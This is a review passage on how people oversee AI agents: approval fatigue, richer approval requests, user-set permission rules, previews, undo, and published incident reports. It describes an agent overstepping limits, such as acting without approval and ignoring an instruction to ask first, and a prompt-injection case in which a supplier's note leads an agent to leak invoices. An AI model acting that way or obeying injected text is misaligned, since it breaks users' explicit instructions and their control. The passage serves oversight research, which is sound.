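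Frequent approval of an agent's requests is a poor sign of trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from them to ask less often could be interpreting fatigue as permission.

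People can make better decisions when an agent's request for approval is more informative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor summary totals but not the underlying invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the person reviewing it knows how the agent made the report.

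The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
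| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design showed in one place that the attachment came from the raw invoices and that the agent was about to send it. This seems better than displaying the full log, because it took less time and led to fewer mistakes. But each design had only 20 participants, and the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that adding information to the bare description helps.

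In real use, unsafe requests rarely make up half of the total, which changes the trade-off. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. The consequence design would then stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate actions and spend nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments or private records but not for routine edits. People who seldom met an unsafe request would probably also become less careful, which the experiment was too short to show.

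Software can reduce the burden by enforcing limits itself. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracked where the contents of each file came from. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the blocking slightly disrupted legitimate work. A person would then need to judge only the cases the monitor could not decide.

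### Rules that people set in advance

People could also reduce the number of requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the others to the person. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

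People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, about 20 percentage points more than people who set their own rules. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most of the rules left the decision for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

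One of the three designs let through noticeably more unauthorised actions than the others, but participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the designs.

The rules might work better if the interface encouraged people to choose "never" where they meant it, but they would also have to cover the right actions. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into such categories, and a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. A user who saw the rule on the screen would have had no sign that it missed those tools, as with the unread rules in the subfolder.

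### Acting without a preview

People can regret handing over a task even when an agent does it fairly well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can change files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first. Students rated their trust at 3.10 out of 5 for this task and 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for this task and no higher than 2.85 for any other.

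All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. One had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to pause. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning the person regrets that the agent acted without approval, not that it did the work badly. However, the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may have come from weaker emails.

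*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) separated the effect of ignoring a user's wishes from the effect of making mistakes by keeping the agent's work correct. Thirty people read accounts of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. In one account, the user had told the agent always to ask before adding anything to a calendar, and it later added an entry without asking. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. In one sequence, the agent then went back to asking, but trust recovered only to 3.43, compared with 4.43 at the start, even though people considered its final action appropriate.

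Some lasting loss of trust is reasonable here, as it is with robots that break promises, because the agent had shown that it might ignore an explicit instruction. But these participants were judging written scenarios and might have forgiven a useful agent more easily in their own work.

A preview would have addressed both complaints. Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews, though Pochampally and colleagues did not test a version with them. An email is easy to preview because the person sees exactly what the agent will send. For a long coding task, the agent can usually offer only a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve the whole plan instead of each step, which avoids many interruptions.

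Some evidence suggests that plans help people understand what an agent will do. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which presenting a plan in a structured form improved users' understanding. But agents do not always follow their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that they dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Developers were no more likely to later change the agent's code when the agent had departed from its plan, so departures were often harmless and may have been sensible. Still, a person who approved only the plan would not have approved everything the agent did. Approval would mean more if software compared each action with the plan and paused the agent before any risky action that was not in the plan.

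### What undo can and cannot repair

An undo function limits the harm from misplaced trust, though it does not help people judge when to trust an agent. It could also reduce approval fatigue if agents asked for approval only before actions they could not reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request make clear whether the action is reversible. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers mentioned reversibility, observability or limits on the agent.

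In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, only 11 of the 1,372 damaging episodes were hard to reverse, which suggests that undo could deal with most visible damage. Five of those 11 affected systems outside the project, where restoring the developer's files would not have helped, just as it would not unsend an email.

Undo also depends on the person noticing the mistake and knowing which version was sound. In the case of the unread rules, the user's backups already contained the corrupted file. A list of every file the agent had changed, with the time of each change, would have made it easier to find a clean copy. None of this shows that people rely on agents more appropriately when they can undo the agents' actions. They might check less, as some pilots flew lower once they had collision protection.

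### When a developer publishes its agents' failures

Users can also learn about an agent's limits from its past failures. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. OpenAI knows more about each case than any outsider, but it also decides which cases to publish and how to describe them.

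Such disclosure may lead readers to trust the agents less because of the failures and trust the company more because it admitted them. Neither change would necessarily make trust more accurate. The nineteen cases show what can go wrong, but readers cannot tell how often it happens without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how the failures were found. A company could appear less safe than another simply because it searched harder for failures.

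The effect of OpenAI's disclosures on trust is uncertain. Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence about incidents in general. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

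Developers who hand more work to agents may both hear of more incidents and have more requests to approve, so this result does not show that reading about incidents makes people careless. But it also does not support the idea that awareness alone leads to closer checking. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving incident reports to some developers and not others, then comparing how the two groups handle safe and unsafe requests over the following weeks.

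The content of the reports may matter as much as their number. A report that an agent deleted files gives users reason to worry but little idea of what to change. If the report also shows whether an enforced limit failed or the user had relied on a written instruction, other users can check whether they depend on the same protection. Public bug reports, like the ones Yan analysed, sometimes contain this detail, and the developer does not choose which ones users file.
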